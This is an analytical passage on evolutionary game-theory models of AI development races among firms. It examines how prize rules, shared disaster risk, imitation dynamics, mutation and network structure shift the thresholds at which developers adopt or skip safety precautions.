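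Splitting the prize while keeping the baseline's averages per round has an even stronger effect. The risk-dominance boundary becomes 1 − 1/s, the same as the collective boundary, so the dilemma zone disappears. A safe developer now gains from its rival's speed, because the race ends sooner and it receives its smaller share earlier. Unsafe play still spreads when the risk is below 0.33, but at those risks it also earns the developers more. The dilemma in a short race therefore depends on the prize going entirely or almost entirely to whoever finishes first.

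The share q can also be read as a probability, because expected payoffs are the same whether the unsafe developer always takes a share q of the prize or wins all of it with probability q. The boundary is 0.40 when the unsafe developer wins three races in four and 0.57 when it wins nine in ten. This agrees with Emery-Xu and colleagues' finding that a more decisive race is usually more dangerous.

The baseline also assumes that the prize is lost if the winner has a disaster, although a safe runner-up might well go on to finish the race. If the surviving developer inherits the prize instead, and two unsafe developers have their disasters independently, the boundary in totals falls from 0.67 to 0.45, because a careful developer can then win the prize after a rival's disaster.

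Making the prize smaller has much less effect. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) models a pledge by firms to give away part of what they win. If the money goes to neither developer, B shrinks equally for safe and unsafe winners and cancels out of the inequality. Giving away 80 percent of the usual prize lowers the boundary, in totals, only from 0.66 to 0.65. A pledge that shares the money with the losing developer would work like a lower q, so who receives the money matters more than how much is given.

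*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* separates similar forces in a model without imitation. It splits what it calls the racing hurdle into parts for discounting, the hazard that firms impose on one another, and the contest itself.

### More than two developers

Han and colleagues extend the baseline to races among N developers, drawn at random from the population. A conditionally safe developer in such a group plays SAFE only if everyone in the group did so in the previous round. In a short race the collective boundary stays at 1 − 1/s, and safe play is risk-dominant if

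p_r > 1 − 1/(N H_N s),

where H_N is the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/N. For two developers N H_N is 3, which gives the baseline formula. For five developers it is 11.4, and at s = 1.5 the boundary is 0.94.

The factor N H_N measures how rarely a safe developer wins. During a takeover, the population passes through every mixture of strategies. On average over this period, a developer in a group of five is equally likely to meet zero, one, two, three or four safe rivals. A safe developer gets part of the prize only when all four rivals are safe, and each developer then takes a fifth. A single unsafe rival finishes ahead of the safe developers and leaves them nothing. A safe developer's average share is therefore 1/25 of the prize.

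An unsafe developer wins in every case and splits the prize only with other unsafe developers. It gets the whole prize, a half, a third, a quarter or a fifth, depending on how many unsafe developers there are. Its average share is 0.457, which is 11.4 times the safe developer's share, before accounting for the speed factor and the disaster risk.

The extension inherits both assumptions already examined, and the prize rule again does most of the work.

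| Developers in the race, s = 1.5 | Published boundary | Totals, winner takes all | Totals, split by speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.78 | 0.67 | 0.18 |
| 3 | 0.88 | 0.82 | 0.24 |
| 5 | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.28 |
| 10 | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.31 |

If the prize is split, the boundary calculated from total payoffs never rises above 1 − 1/s, or 0.33 here, however many developers join. If the prize is split and payoffs are averaged per round, the boundary equals 1 − 1/s for any number of developers, so even a crowded race has no dilemma zone. The finding that more competitors enlarge the dilemma zone holds for short races with one winner.

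For their long-race results for groups, Han and colleagues also simplify by assuming that customers catch either all the unsafe developers in a group or none of them. In the two-developer model, customers catch each one separately, so the group formula with N = 2 doesn't reproduce the two-developer one. At a detection probability of 0.5, with b = 4 and c = 1, the collective boundary in a very long race is 0.33 under separate detection and 0 under joint detection. Part of any difference between two developers and five in a long race may therefore come from the different detection assumptions.

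### Who suffers when a disaster happens

In the extension with shared risk, a disaster at an unsafe developer also destroys a fraction γ of its safe rival's payoff, where γ ranges from 0 to 1.

In a short race, raising γ from 0 to 1 only moves the risk-dominance boundary from 0.774 to 0.777, because the rival has almost nothing to lose. A safe developer that loses the prize earns 0.84 per round, compared with 51 when two safe developers share it.

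In a long race, a safe developer's payoff comes mostly from market income, so losing some of it to rivals' accidents matters. Unsafe play is therefore favoured over a wider range as γ rises. In a race of a million rounds, the risk-dominance boundary is 0.56 at γ = 0, 0.62 at γ = 0.5 and 0.70 at γ = 1. The collective boundary does not change, and Han and colleagues conclude that shared risk improves welfare in long races because it allows more beneficial innovation.

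The result that accidents do more good by hurting more developers seems odd, and it depends on an omission in the payoff table. The formula applies γ when a safe developer meets an unsafe one, but not when two unsafe developers meet. In an unsafe pair, each developer loses its payoff with probability p_r from its own disaster, but is unaffected by the other's. If a disaster hurts any rival, and disasters are independent, each payoff in an unsafe pair must also be multiplied by 1 − γp_r.

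| γ = 1, s = 1.5 | Private risk | Shared risk, published | Shared risk, unsafe pairs included |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short race, collective boundary | 0.34 | 0.34 | 0.19 |
| Short race, risk-dominance boundary | 0.77 | 0.78 | 0.71 |
| Long race, collective boundary | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.29 |
| Long race, risk-dominance boundary | 0.56 | 0.70 | 0.55 |

When shared risk also applies to pairs of unsafe developers, it no longer helps unsafe play in long races. It lowers the collective boundary in both kinds of race, so developers have more to gain from safety. The boundary that governs copying moves less or hardly at all, so the dilemma zone widens in both.

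A loser in the baseline has little at stake partly because it cares only about its own income. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* builds on the model by Armstrong and colleagues, in which a disaster leaves every firm with nothing and a loser with enmity e still values a rival's safe success at 1 − e. The paper gives each of n equally matched firms an expected payoff of

(1/n) × safety + ((n − 1)/n)(1 − e) × safety,

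where safety is the probability that the winner's AI works. With two developers, and a safety of 1 for SAFE and 1 − p_r for UNSAFE, the risk-dominance test gives a boundary of 2e/(2 + e). At e = 1 this is 2/3, the result for totals with a winner-takes-all prize. At e = 0.5 it is 0.40, and at e = 0.2 it is 0.18. A shared catastrophe discourages unsafe play only to the extent that developers would be content to see a rival succeed.

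The risk can also apply more narrowly than in the baseline. In the game that Fernández Domingos and Han designed, which *Humans Are More Diverse* reuses, both players build up risk with each UNSAFE choice, but only the winner or tied winners face the setback. Under this rule, it would be correct to leave the disaster risk out of the conditionally safe payoff, as the baseline does, because that strategy always loses to an always unsafe rival.

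The rule that only the winner bears the risk has a large effect when the risk is high. Fernández Domingos and Han report that conditionally safe is the only equilibrium strategy in their game at a maximum risk of 0.9. At that risk, an always unsafe player expects a payoff of 6.8 against another always unsafe player. A conditionally safe player facing the same opponent copies its unsafe play and loses the race by half a step, but expects 16.6 because the loser bears no risk. If the loser also bore the risk of its own unsafe rounds, it would expect only about 3, and always unsafe would also be an equilibrium at 0.9.

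The laggard in the earlier example with v = 2 was willing to play SAFE once the disaster risk passed 0.81, but if only winners can have disasters, it has no reason to play SAFE, however high the risk is.

### Penalties that outlast one round

In the variant with lasting penalties, the formula that Han and colleagues use in effect divides the race into blocks of u rounds, and a developer that customers catch within a block earns nothing until the next block begins. Over a block, an unsafe developer earns income in an average share of rounds equal to

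[(1 − p_fo) + (1 − p_fo)² + … + (1 − p_fo)^u] / u.

With a detection probability of 0.1, an unsafe developer keeps 90 percent of its market income if u = 1 and 59 percent if u = 10. A safe rival takes over the lost sales.

In the published payoff for two unsafe developers, a developer takes the whole market only in the round in which customers catch its rival, not in the later rounds in which the rival is still excluded. A safe developer's payoff includes those later rounds. Including them for unsafe developers too raises their income and moves the boundary up.

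| Block length u, race of a million rounds | Share of rounds with income | Risk-dominance boundary, published | With the rival's absence counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.56 | 0.56 |
| 2 | 0.86 | 0.50 | 0.51 |
| 5 | 0.74 | 0.34 | 0.38 |
| 10 | 0.59 | 0.04 | 0.14 |

Either way, penalties that last a few rounds have a large effect in a long race, even without more monitoring. Speed still matters, since at s = 3 the boundary for u = 10 is still 0.33 when the rival's absence is counted.

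In a race of 100 rounds, raising u from 1 to 10 lowers the boundary only from 0.774 to 0.769, because the penalty takes away market income but not the prize. Suppose instead that a developer forfeits its claim to the prize the first time customers catch it, and that nobody inherits a forfeited prize. An always unsafe developer at s = 1.5 must then get through about 67 rounds undetected. If f is the probability that it does, the boundary becomes roughly 1 − 1/(3sf). A detection probability of only 1 percent per round makes f about 0.51 and lowers the boundary from 0.78 to 0.57. Above about 2.2 percent, always safe is risk-dominant at any disaster risk. The baseline's finding that monitoring hardly matters in a short race therefore depends on penalties being small compared with the prize.

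### The changes side by side

The table shows where risk dominance switches between the always-safe and always-unsafe strategies when s = 1.5. Short races last 100 rounds and long races last a million. Averaging payoffs over rounds is separate from the choice between adding up and averaging a developer's payoffs across its rivals, which arises only in networks.

| Assumption | Changed form | Effect on the boundary | Effect of s after the change |
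|---|---|---|---|
| Payoff is an average per round | Total for the whole race | Short: 0.78 to 0.67, and the collective boundary falls from 0.33 to 0 | None |
| Winner takes all | Prize split by speed, averages per round | Short: 0.78 to 0.33, the same as the collective boundary | Raises both boundaries equally |
| Winner takes all, average per round | Prize split by speed, totals | Short: 0.78 to 0.18 | Raises it, from 0 at s = 1 towards 0.67 |
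| Two developers | Five developers | Short: 0.78 to 0.94 | Raises it slightly, to 0.97 at s = 3 |
| Disaster hurts only the unsafe developer | Safe rival loses everything too | Short: almost none. Long: 0.56 to 0.70 | Raises it |
| Disaster hurts only the unsafe developer | Any rival loses everything too | Short: 0.78 to 0.71. Long: 0.56 to 0.55 | Raises it |
| Detection costs one round of income | Income lost for the rest of a ten-round block | Short: almost none. Long: 0.56 to 0.14 | Raises it, to 0.33 in a long race at s = 3 |

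## How the results depend on how developers copy each other

The boundaries of the dilemma zone depend on both the payoffs and how developers respond to them. The figures below use the baseline payoffs of a short race (s = 1.5, b = 4, c = 1, B = 10,000, W = 100 and a detection probability of 0.5) and vary only how developers change strategy. Figures without a named source were calculated for this reference from the published payoffs.

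### The share of safe developers at which an industry tips

The prize decides almost everything in a short race, so the derivation can ignore market income. Let the unit of payoff be B/(2W), the prize income of a safe developer that ties with another safe one, and write a = (1 − p_r)s. An always safe developer then earns 1 against its own kind and 0 against an always unsafe one. An always unsafe developer earns 2a against a safe rival and a against another unsafe one. If x is the share of safe developers in a very large population, the average payoffs are

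f_safe = x and f_unsafe = 2ax + a(1 − x) = a(1 + x).

They are equal at

x* = a/(1 − a).

The share x* is the tipping point under the replicator equation.

| Disaster risk | a | Tipping share, prize only | Tipping share, market income included |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.45 | 0.82 | 0.79 |
| 0.8 | 0.30 | 0.43 | 0.39 |
| 0.9 | 0.15 | 0.18 | 0.14 |

The tipping share is below 1 only if a is below one half, which means the risk must be above 1 − 1/(2s), or 0.67. This is the same condition found earlier for a safe industry to resist a few defectors.

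The share is one half when a is one third, which happens at a risk of 1 − 1/(3s), or 0.78. This is the upper boundary of the dilemma zone, which Han and colleagues derived from risk dominance in a finite population. So at risks between 0.67 and 0.78, a mostly safe industry can stay safe under the replicator equation, while the finite-population analysis predicts an unsafe one.

### Why the two methods disagree

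At a disaster risk of 0.7, a very large industry in which 90 percent of developers are safe returns to being entirely safe under the replicator equation. In the stationary distribution for a population of 100 with β = 0.1 and rare mutations, the population spends practically all of its time in the unsafe state.

A single unsafe newcomer among 99 safe developers earns less than they do, and the payoffs don't favour its strategy until 21 developers use it. The unsafe strategy takes over about once in 2,600 attempts. A safe newcomer in an unsafe industry needs 80 safe developers before the payoffs favour its strategy, and it has practically no chance of reaching that number. A safe industry therefore eventually becomes unsafe and never recovers, so nearly all of an unlimited future is unsafe. But if one unsafe newcomer appeared each year, and each one's strategy either took over or vanished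 before the next arrived, the industry would stay safe for about 2,600 years on average.

The replicator equation shows how an industry changes from its present state, and the stationary distribution shows how much time it spends in each state once the starting state no longer matters. In *The Tragedy of the AI Commons*, LaCroix and Mohseni (2020) study a game in which AI researchers decide whether to follow ethical guidelines, using the direction of selection for the short run and the stationary distribution for the long run. In some of their cases, a mixture of followers and non-followers is stable, yet in the long run the population spends most of its time with nobody following the guidelines. For a race that lasts years or decades, the short-run result is usually more relevant, but it requires knowing how many developers are safe today.

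The assumed starting mixture of strategies can also move the boundary. Han describes 100 development teams that initially choose at random among the three basic strategies. In a short race, a conditionally safe team does about as badly against an unsafe team as an always safe team does, so two thirds of the teams effectively start out safe. By the tipping formula, a large industry that starts this way becomes safe if the risk is above 1 − 2/(5s), or 0.73. If it starts with equal numbers of always safe and always unsafe teams, the threshold is 0.78.

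In *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings*, simulations of well-mixed populations with β = 1 agree with the analytic boundaries. Any run with strong selection that starts with half the developers safe would reproduce the upper boundary, because the tipping share there is one half. Such agreement confirms the algebra but gives little information about an industry that starts with a different mix of safe and unsafe developers.

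### How closely developers follow payoffs

In a short race at a risk of 0.6, with 50 safe and 50 unsafe developers, the unsafe ones earn 19.5 more per round. In a race of a million rounds, the safe ones earn only 0.86 more. The table shows how the same selection strength β affects each race when developers can only be always safe or always unsafe.

| β | Short race: chance that a safe developer copies an unsafe one | Short race: long-run share of time all unsafe | Long race: chance that an unsafe developer copies a safe one | Long race: long-run share of time all unsafe |
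|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 50.5% | 87% | 50.0% | 48% |
| 0.01 | 55% | practically 100% | 50.2% | 30% |
| 0.1 | 88% | practically 100% | 52% | 0.02% |
| 1 | practically 100% | practically 100% | 70% | practically 0% |

The payoff gap is about 23 times smaller in the long race than in the short one, so developers in the long race need a selection strength β of more than 2 to follow payoffs as closely as developers in the short race do at β = 0.1. A figure that compares the two races at a single β therefore also compares strong selection with weak selection. Even so, β = 0.1 is enough to keep the long race almost entirely safe in the long run.

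Han and colleagues checked their short-race results at β = 0.001, 0.01 and 0.1, and compared short and long races at 0.01, 0.1 and 1. At every value, Always unsafe prevailed over a wider range of risks in short races than in long ones. This agreement is partly built into the model, since β does not affect which strategy is risk-dominant. β does change how sharply behaviour switches at the boundary. At a risk of 0.7 and β = 0.001, for instance, the industry is unsafe only 69 percent of the time, although unsafe play is clearly favoured.

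The strength of selection, β, also changes how long a safe industry lasts. At the same risk, an unsafe newcomer takes over a safe industry about once in 69 attempts at β = 0.01, once in 2,600 at β = 0.1 and once in 10²³ at β = 1. The stationary distribution is almost entirely unsafe in all three cases, but at β = 1 no real industry that starts safe would ever reach it. The long-run prediction therefore applies less to an already safe industry as selection gets stronger.

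Han and colleagues see no need for regulation in the compliance and innovation zones, but they suggest that encouraging the favoured behaviour there could still help if β is low, meaning that developers are exploring and not yet imitating the most successful strategy enough.

### Frequent experiments

Han and colleagues include mutation in their models because without it a uniform population could never change. They assume that mutation is very rare, as does *α-Rank* (2019), a method for ranking strategies in games with several players. This assumption rules out both lasting mixtures of strategies and the possibility that several developers experiment at the same time and together push the industry past its tipping point.

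Suppose that a developer reviewing its strategy picks one of the two at random with probability μ and otherwise copies by the Fermi rule. In a large population, the safe share then changes at the rate

(1 − μ) x(1 − x) tanh(β(f_safe − f_unsafe)/2) + μ(1/2 − x).

The second term pulls the population towards an even split, which at a risk of 0.7 lies on the unsafe side of the tipping point. With β = 0.1, a safe industry stays safe only if the experimentation rate μ is below about 3 percent. Above that, so many developers experiment that the industry ends up on the unsafe side whatever its starting mixture. With β = 1, the threshold is about 20 percent.

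At a risk of 0.9, experiments help safety because an evenly split industry moves toward safety. An industry that began unsafe stays unsafe only if the rate of experiments, μ, is below about 2 percent. When μ is 5 percent, the industry ends up about 97 percent unsafe at a risk of 0.7 and about 97 percent safe at 0.9, wherever it starts. Frequent experiments thus lead to the outcome that risk dominance predicts, and soon enough to matter.

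With three strategies, frequent mutation also moves the boundary. *Mutation-selection equilibrium in games with multiple strategies* (Antal, Traulsen and colleagues, 2008) studies weak selection at any mutation rate. It shows that one condition determines which strategies are more common than average when mutation is low, another does so when mutation is high, and a weighted sum of the two applies at every rate in between. When mutation is very high, all strategies are about equally common at any moment, so a strategy is favoured if it earns more than average against an equal mixture. In the short race, always unsafe earns 5a/3 against this mixture, and each of the two safe strategies earns 2/3. Unsafe play is then favoured only if a is above 0.4, so the boundary falls from 0.78 to 0.73.

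Han and colleagues say that assuming rare mutation does not affect their analytical results. This is true of the formulas that compare two strategies. With three strategies, the mutation rate can affect which is most common, although the shift is modest here.

A non-exhaustive search found one evolutionary AI race model with frequent mutation, by Fernández Domingos and Han, and none in which developers learn by working out their best reply. Fernández Domingos and Han varied both the strength of selection, β, and the mutation rate. As β rises, the population concentrates on a single strategy, and as mutation becomes more frequent, the model's four strategies become about equally common. They report stable results for β above 1 over a large range of mutation rates. Selection is very strong at these values because payoffs in the model total several tens of units. At their reference value of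 β = 2, a developer copies a rival that is ahead by a single unit 88 percent of the time.

LaCroix and Mohseni also used frequent mutation, at a rate of 10 percent, but their game does not model a race or speed. They argue that the direction of selection in their game is the same for any positive finite β and any mutation rate short of complete randomness.

### Developers who calculate, or who see only results

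A developer that plays a best reply adopts whichever strategy would earn it the most against the current mix of strategies. In a large population with two strategies, this gives the same tipping share as copying does. The two rules differ when everyone already uses the same strategy. In an all-safe industry at a risk of 0.6, a developer could raise its payoff from 51 to 60.5 by switching to UNSAFE. A developer that plays a best reply would switch at once, but developers that only copy, without mutation, would stay safe because they have no UNSAFE developer to copy.

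When developers calculate their best strategy instead of copying each other, the results also depend on which strategies they can think of. Fernández Domingos and Han show that if developers can only be always safe or always unsafe, a population made up entirely of either type is stable at maximum risks between about 0.52 and 0.92. If developers can also open with UNSAFE and then copy the rival, always safe is no longer an equilibrium at any of the three risk levels studied.

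The same opening would work in the baseline's short race, where it carries only about one hundredth of the full disaster risk. Against a rival that is always safe, it earns about 100 per round, almost twice the 51 that two safe developers each earn. A conditionally safe rival makes up the lost half step in the second round. The tipping shares in the first table therefore assume that developers never cheat just once. If they can, a safe industry needs enough members that retaliate.

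Another difficulty is that real imitators see actual results, whereas the Fermi rule in these models compares expected payoffs, with the disaster risk already averaged in. If developers instead compared only the outcomes of their latest races and always copied whoever did better, an unsafe developer that avoided disaster would have earned at least 76 per round, more than any safe developer, and one that had a disaster would have earned nothing, less than any safe developer. An unsafe developer would therefore win a comparison with a safe one with probability 1 − p_r, whoever their rivals were.

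Under this rule, safe play spreads when the risk is above 0.5, and unsafe play spreads when it is below. The speed factor no longer matters, and there is no tipping point. The rule is as simple as the Fermi rule and about as plausible, yet it moves the upper boundary from 0.78 to 0.50. Like the baseline, it assumes that a ruined developer stays in business and copies a safe one. If disasters instead drove developers out of the market, newcomers might copy the unsafe developers that had been lucky enough to survive.

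### A handful of developers as a population of 100

Only a few developers can compete to build the largest AI systems, and the number matters because no developer races against itself. In a small population, an unsafe developer noticeably lowers the average payoff of the rivals it is compared with. With a population of Z developers and races that are still between two of them, always safe is risk-dominant in a short race if

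p_r > 1 − (Z − 2)/(s(3Z − 2)).

| Developers in the population (Z) | Boundary at s = 1.5 |
|---|---|
| 100 | 0.78 |
| 10 | 0.81 |
| 5 | 0.85 |
| 3 | 0.90 |
| 2 | 1 |

With only two developers, the unsafe one always beats the safe one when they are compared, so safe play is never favoured, however high the risk. At a risk of 0.8, the same payoffs favour safe play among 100 developers and unsafe play among five.

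The odds of a takeover change even more with the number of developers. At a risk of 0.7 and β = 0.1, a lone unsafe developer takes over a safe industry of 100 once in about 2,600 attempts, but a safe industry of five in about 60 percent of attempts. A safe industry's long resistance therefore depends on having many developers who copy each other.

In the five-developer case, imitation and strategic reasoning can also lead to different outcomes. When one of the five is unsafe, it earns 45.4 per round and the four safe ones earn 38.7 each, so imitators copy it. But the unsafe developer would have earned 51 by staying safe, so a developer that reasoned about its own options would not have defected. Once one has defected, any one of the others would gain slightly by skipping safety too, earning 39.8 instead of 38.7. Strategic developers could therefore keep all five safe if each trusted the others,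 whereas imitators probably would not.

Strategic developers also consider how rivals will respond, but the copying rule does not include this. In the two-firm model of *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, a firm has more reason to break an arrangement to slow down when its rival needs longer to respond, because it can build a bigger lead in the meantime. In the evolutionary models, the time others take to copy a strategy does not affect the payoff from adopting it.

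A defender of the evolutionary models could answer that copying represents organisational learning, because companies hire from successful rivals, adopt their practices, drop their own when they seem to be failing, and rarely solve a game before they act. The 100 players could also represent individual researchers, as in LaCroix and Mohseni's model, where the groups are laboratories or university departments. Treating players as researchers suits research norms, which many people can adopt individually, better than it suits a prize that goes to a whole company.

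Han and colleagues describe their copying rule only as social learning. This justification is more convincing for long races, in which developers earn market income in every round and can see which rivals are gaining customers. It is weaker for a short race to a single large prize, because nobody knows which strategy worked best until the race is over, and by then the winner may have no rivals left to copy it. Yet the dilemma zone that Han and colleagues want to regulate for safety lies in short races. If such a race happens only once, its result depends mainly on what developers believe beforehand about the risk and about each other, and a model of copying has to represent those beliefs in its starting mix of strategies.

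## Simulations in which developers have unequal numbers of rivals

In the models so far, every developer can meet and copy every other. Real companies compete with only some firms, and a few compete in many markets at once. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2022) replaces the well-mixed population with networks in which linked developers race and can copy each other. Its main finding is that developers skip safety less often in short races when some have far more rivals than others.

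### How the simulated networks differ

Each developer is either always safe or always unsafe. The researchers left out conditional strategies to keep the problem manageable, and they expect that adding them would change little in short races and more in long ones. Each developer starts with one of the two strategies at random and races every neighbour. Its success is the sum of its payoffs from these races. It may then copy the strategy of a randomly chosen neighbour, with a probability given by the Fermi rule.

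| Network | Developers | Rivals per developer | Length of a run, in generations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete graph (well-mixed) | 100 | 99 | 1,000 |
| Square lattice | 1,024 | 4, or 8 in a variant | 1,000 |
| Barabási–Albert | 1,000 | 4 on average, very unequal | 10,000 |
| Dorogovtsev–Mendes–Samukhin | 1,000 | 4 on average, very unequal | 10,000 |

Each generation has as many copying steps as there are developers. The lattice is a grid whose opposite edges join, so no developer sits at a border.

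The last two networks are scale-free, which means that a few developers, called hubs, have many links and most have very few. Both networks grow by adding one developer at a time. In a Barabási–Albert network, a newcomer links to two existing developers and is more likely to choose those that already have many links. In a Dorogovtsev–Mendes–Samukhin network, the newcomer picks an existing link at random and connects to the developers at both ends. Those two developers are already rivals, so the network has many triangles of mutual rivals, a property called high clustering.

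In a large network built by either method, the share of developers with at least k links is 6/(k(k + 1)). Half of the developers therefore have two rivals and 70 percent have fewer than the average of four, while the best-connected developer out of 1,000 has around 70 rivals. The researchers define a hub as a developer with at least a third as many links as the best-connected one, which gives roughly ten hubs.

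The simulations of short races, which last 100 rounds, varied the speed factor from 1 to 5 in steps of 0.25 and the disaster risk from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.05, with a detection probability of 0.5. The simulations of long races, which last a million rounds, held the speed factor at 1.5 and varied the risk and the detection probability. The prize, the round benefit and the safety cost kept their baseline values. Every data point averages 250 runs, with 25 on each of ten networks generated for each scale-free kind.

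At the selection strength used, β = 1, a developer will 99 percent of the time copy a neighbour whose payoff is five units higher. Payoff gaps in a short race are often in the tens or hundreds, so copying is almost deterministic. The simulations also have no mutation, so a strategy that disappears never returns, and the result can depend on which strategies the ten or so hubs start with. An average of 40 percent unsafe play may therefore combine runs that ended almost entirely safe with others that ended almost entirely unsafe.

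Developers normally updated their strategies one at a time (asynchronous updating). Synchronous updating, in which all developers reconsider at once, gave similar results. This check matters for networks with hubs, because a hub and its rivals can swap strategies in the same step when all developers update at once.

### Short races on lattices and scale-free networks

A population on a lattice behaves like a well-mixed one, except that some developers play safe near the upper boundary of the dilemma zone, where none do in the well-mixed population. Giving each developer eight neighbours instead of four makes almost no difference.

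The payoffs suggest why. With s = 1.5 and a disaster risk of 0.6, a single unsafe developer on a lattice of safe ones wins all four of its races and has an expected total of 242. Each of its neighbours ties three races, loses one and has a total of 155, so the neighbours copy it. Every developer on a lattice has the same number of races, so a safe developer cannot make up for its lost race by competing in more. These totals, and all later figures without a named source, are this reference's calculations from the published payoffs.

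Scale-free networks reduce unsafe play over much of the dilemma zone. The reduction is larger in the clustered network, most clearly at intermediate risks such as 0.5 and 0.65. Near the bottom of the zone, unsafe play still prevails in these networks. Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues summarise the study in *Network Diversity Promotes Safety Adoption in Swift Artificial Intelligence Development* and conclude that the range of risks needing regulation in a short race shrinks but does not vanish.

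### Why hubs turn towards safe play

The researchers sorted developers into groups with low, medium and high numbers of links and followed each group over time in the clustered network. In the dilemma zone, the highly linked developers, or hubs, ended up safer than the rest, and the gap was widest at risks of 0.65 and 0.78. But in the innovation zone, hubs led the move to unsafe play.

They report this pattern without deriving it, but the payoffs may explain it. A hub's income is summed over dozens of races, so it looks far more successful than a neighbour with two rivals, and the neighbour copies its strategy, whether that strategy is safe or unsafe. Once an unsafe hub's rivals also skip safety, it has to share prizes it used to win outright. A safe hub's rivals become safe, and it then shares prizes in races that carry no disaster risk.

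Suppose the disaster risk is 0.5 and s = 1.5. At the start, when about half of every hub's rivals are safe, an unsafe hub earns 57 per race on average and a safe one earns 26. After each hub's rivals have copied it, the unsafe hub earns 38 per race and the safe one earns 51. If two hubs with the same number of links then compare payoffs, the unsafe one copies the safe one.

A developer with two rivals, one of them a hub, compares itself with the hub half of the time. A hub with 50 rivals compares itself with any given rival in only one of every 50 comparisons, on average, and it doesn't copy small rivals because their total payoffs are lower than its own. Small developers therefore adopt a hub's strategy within a few generations, while hubs seldom change theirs.

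How completely they must fall in line depends on the risk. Let q be the share of each hub's rivals that already play the hub's own strategy, and let a be (1 − p_r)s, as before. Counting only the prize, a safe hub earns more than an equally connected unsafe hub if

q > 2a/(1 + a).

The threshold is one half at the upper boundary of the dilemma zone, where a is one third. At the lower boundary, where a is 1, the safe hub catches up only when every rival has copied. The table below includes market income.

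| Disaster risk, s = 1.5 | Share of rivals that must have copied each hub before the safe hub earns more |
|---|---|
| 0.4 | 95% |
| 0.5 | 85% |
| 0.65 | 68% |
| 0.78 | 48% |

This fits the simulations, in which unequal networks help a lot at high risks within the zone but not at low ones. At a risk of 0.4, a safe hub needs almost all of its rivals to agree, and most of them also have other rivals to copy.

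Clustering probably makes agreement easier, because a small developer's second rival often competes with the same hub and copies it too. In a Barabási–Albert network, the second rival may instead copy a different hub and lead the small developer to switch back.

The calculation assumes hubs of equal size. A large unsafe hub still has a higher total payoff than a much smaller safe one, so the largest hubs have the most influence over whether safe or unsafe behaviour spreads through the network.

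### What happens when developers compare payoffs per race

The hub effect depends on adding up each developer's payoffs across its links. In repeat simulations that divided this total by the developer's number of links, the scale-free networks behaved much like the well-mixed population and the lattice.

In one comparison, the disaster risk is 0.5 and a safe hub has 19 safe rivals and one unsafe rival. The unsafe rival's only other rival is a safe developer.

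| | Total | Average per race |
|---|---|---|
| Safe hub with 20 links | 971 | 49 |
| Unsafe developer with 2 links | 151 | 76 |

If developers compare total payoffs, the small developer copies the hub and safe play spreads. If they compare average payoffs, the hub copies the small developer, and the hub's other 19 rivals may follow.

It is debatable whether total or average payoff better suits real developers. A small company may well imitate a large one because its size is easy to see. But a company that wants to know whether skipping safety is profitable would learn more from a rival's profit per product than from its total profit. The researchers suggest that averaging could represent the cost of maintaining each link. Real companies surely have such a cost, since they need staff and computing power for every market they enter. In the main simulations, a hub pays c = 1 per race for its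 precautions, but an unsafe hub competes in 70 races at full speed at no cost.

Using total payoffs also makes selection stronger for hubs than for other developers. A difference of one unit per race becomes 50 units between two hubs with 50 links each, so copying between hubs follows payoffs almost exactly, even when copying between small developers follows them more loosely. This matters in long races, where a race brings in about one unit per round, but hardly matters in short races, where β = 1 already makes copying nearly deterministic.

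### Long races and misplaced imitation

The 2022 paper prints both long-race boundaries with the inequality reversed. It requires the risk p_r to be less than each boundary, but safe play is better for developers, and is risk-dominant, at risks above them, as Han and colleagues derived in the baseline paper. The printed formula for risk dominance also omits the detection probability, so it holds only when customers never catch unsafe developers.

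In the long races that the study examines most closely, the detection rate was 0.6 per round. At that rate, with s = 1.5, a developer's average payoff per round from one race is as follows.

| | against always safe | against always unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| always safe | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| always unsafe, disaster risk 0.1 | 0.9 | 1.2 |
| always unsafe, disaster risk 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.9 |

A safe developer earns more than an unsafe one whether its rival is safe or unsafe, so safe play prevails at any risk in a well-mixed population. Below a risk of 0.22, however, developers would earn more if all were unsafe. Frequent detection causes the same reversal in the baseline. The game resembles a prisoner's dilemma in which skipping safety takes the place of cooperation.

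In long races, developers can get stuck playing safe when they would all earn more by playing unsafe. Scale-free networks help them out of this dilemma, which makes unsafe play more common. At a risk of 0.1, an unsafe hub whose rivals have all copied it earns 1.16 per race, while a safe hub with safe rivals earns 1.0. The researchers conclude that regulators would hardly need to encourage risk-taking in long races, because unequal networks already increase it. The same mechanism makes hubs safer in short races, because it favours whichever strategy earns developers the most when everybody uses it.

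Unsafe play also persists in some simulations at risks above 0.22, where developers would earn more if they were all safe, and clustering strengthens this effect too. This can happen because developers compare payoffs summed over all their races. For example, at a risk of 0.3, a small safe developer might have two unsafe rivals, one of which is a hub with 20 rivals of its own. The small developer earns 2.0 per race and the hub about 0.9, but the hub's total is 18 and the small developer's is 4. The small developer therefore switches to unsafe play, even though the hub earns less per race.

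Averaging payoffs has mixed effects. The supplement reports that, in an area of the long-race results, averaging produces more harmful unsafe play than either the well-mixed population or the lattice.

In these simulations too, unsafe play can be harmful overall once harm to outsiders is counted. With a disaster risk of 0.1, this is true of the unsafe play that hubs spread if a disaster does more than about 1.2 times as much damage to outsiders as a success is worth.

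### Hubs that never skip safety

If small developers copy hubs, a regulator might need to make only the hubs safe. To test this, the researchers made some developers, called safety zealots, always play SAFE, whatever they or their neighbours earned. The researchers chose zealots in order of their number of links, starting with the best-connected developer, until zealots made up 10 percent of the network. In a network of 1,000 developers, the least connected zealots have about seven links.

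In a short race with a risk of 0.5, which is inside the dilemma zone, safe play rose sharply as the first hubs were committed to it. Committing the best-connected medium-sized developers produced a smaller gain that soon levelled off. Commitment had a stronger effect in the clustered network than in the other.

The researchers then committed the same 10 percent of developers in the opposite order, starting with medium-sized developers and finishing with the largest hubs. The sharp early rise disappeared. This is the study's best evidence that the effect comes from the largest hubs, because the two tests end with the same committed developers and differ only in the order.

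Committed hubs reduced unsafe play more gradually at a risk of 0.1, which is in the innovation zone. The researchers think this suggests that a regulator who doesn't know the risk could safely start with a few hubs, since it would gain much if the race were in the dilemma zone and lose little if it were in the innovation zone.

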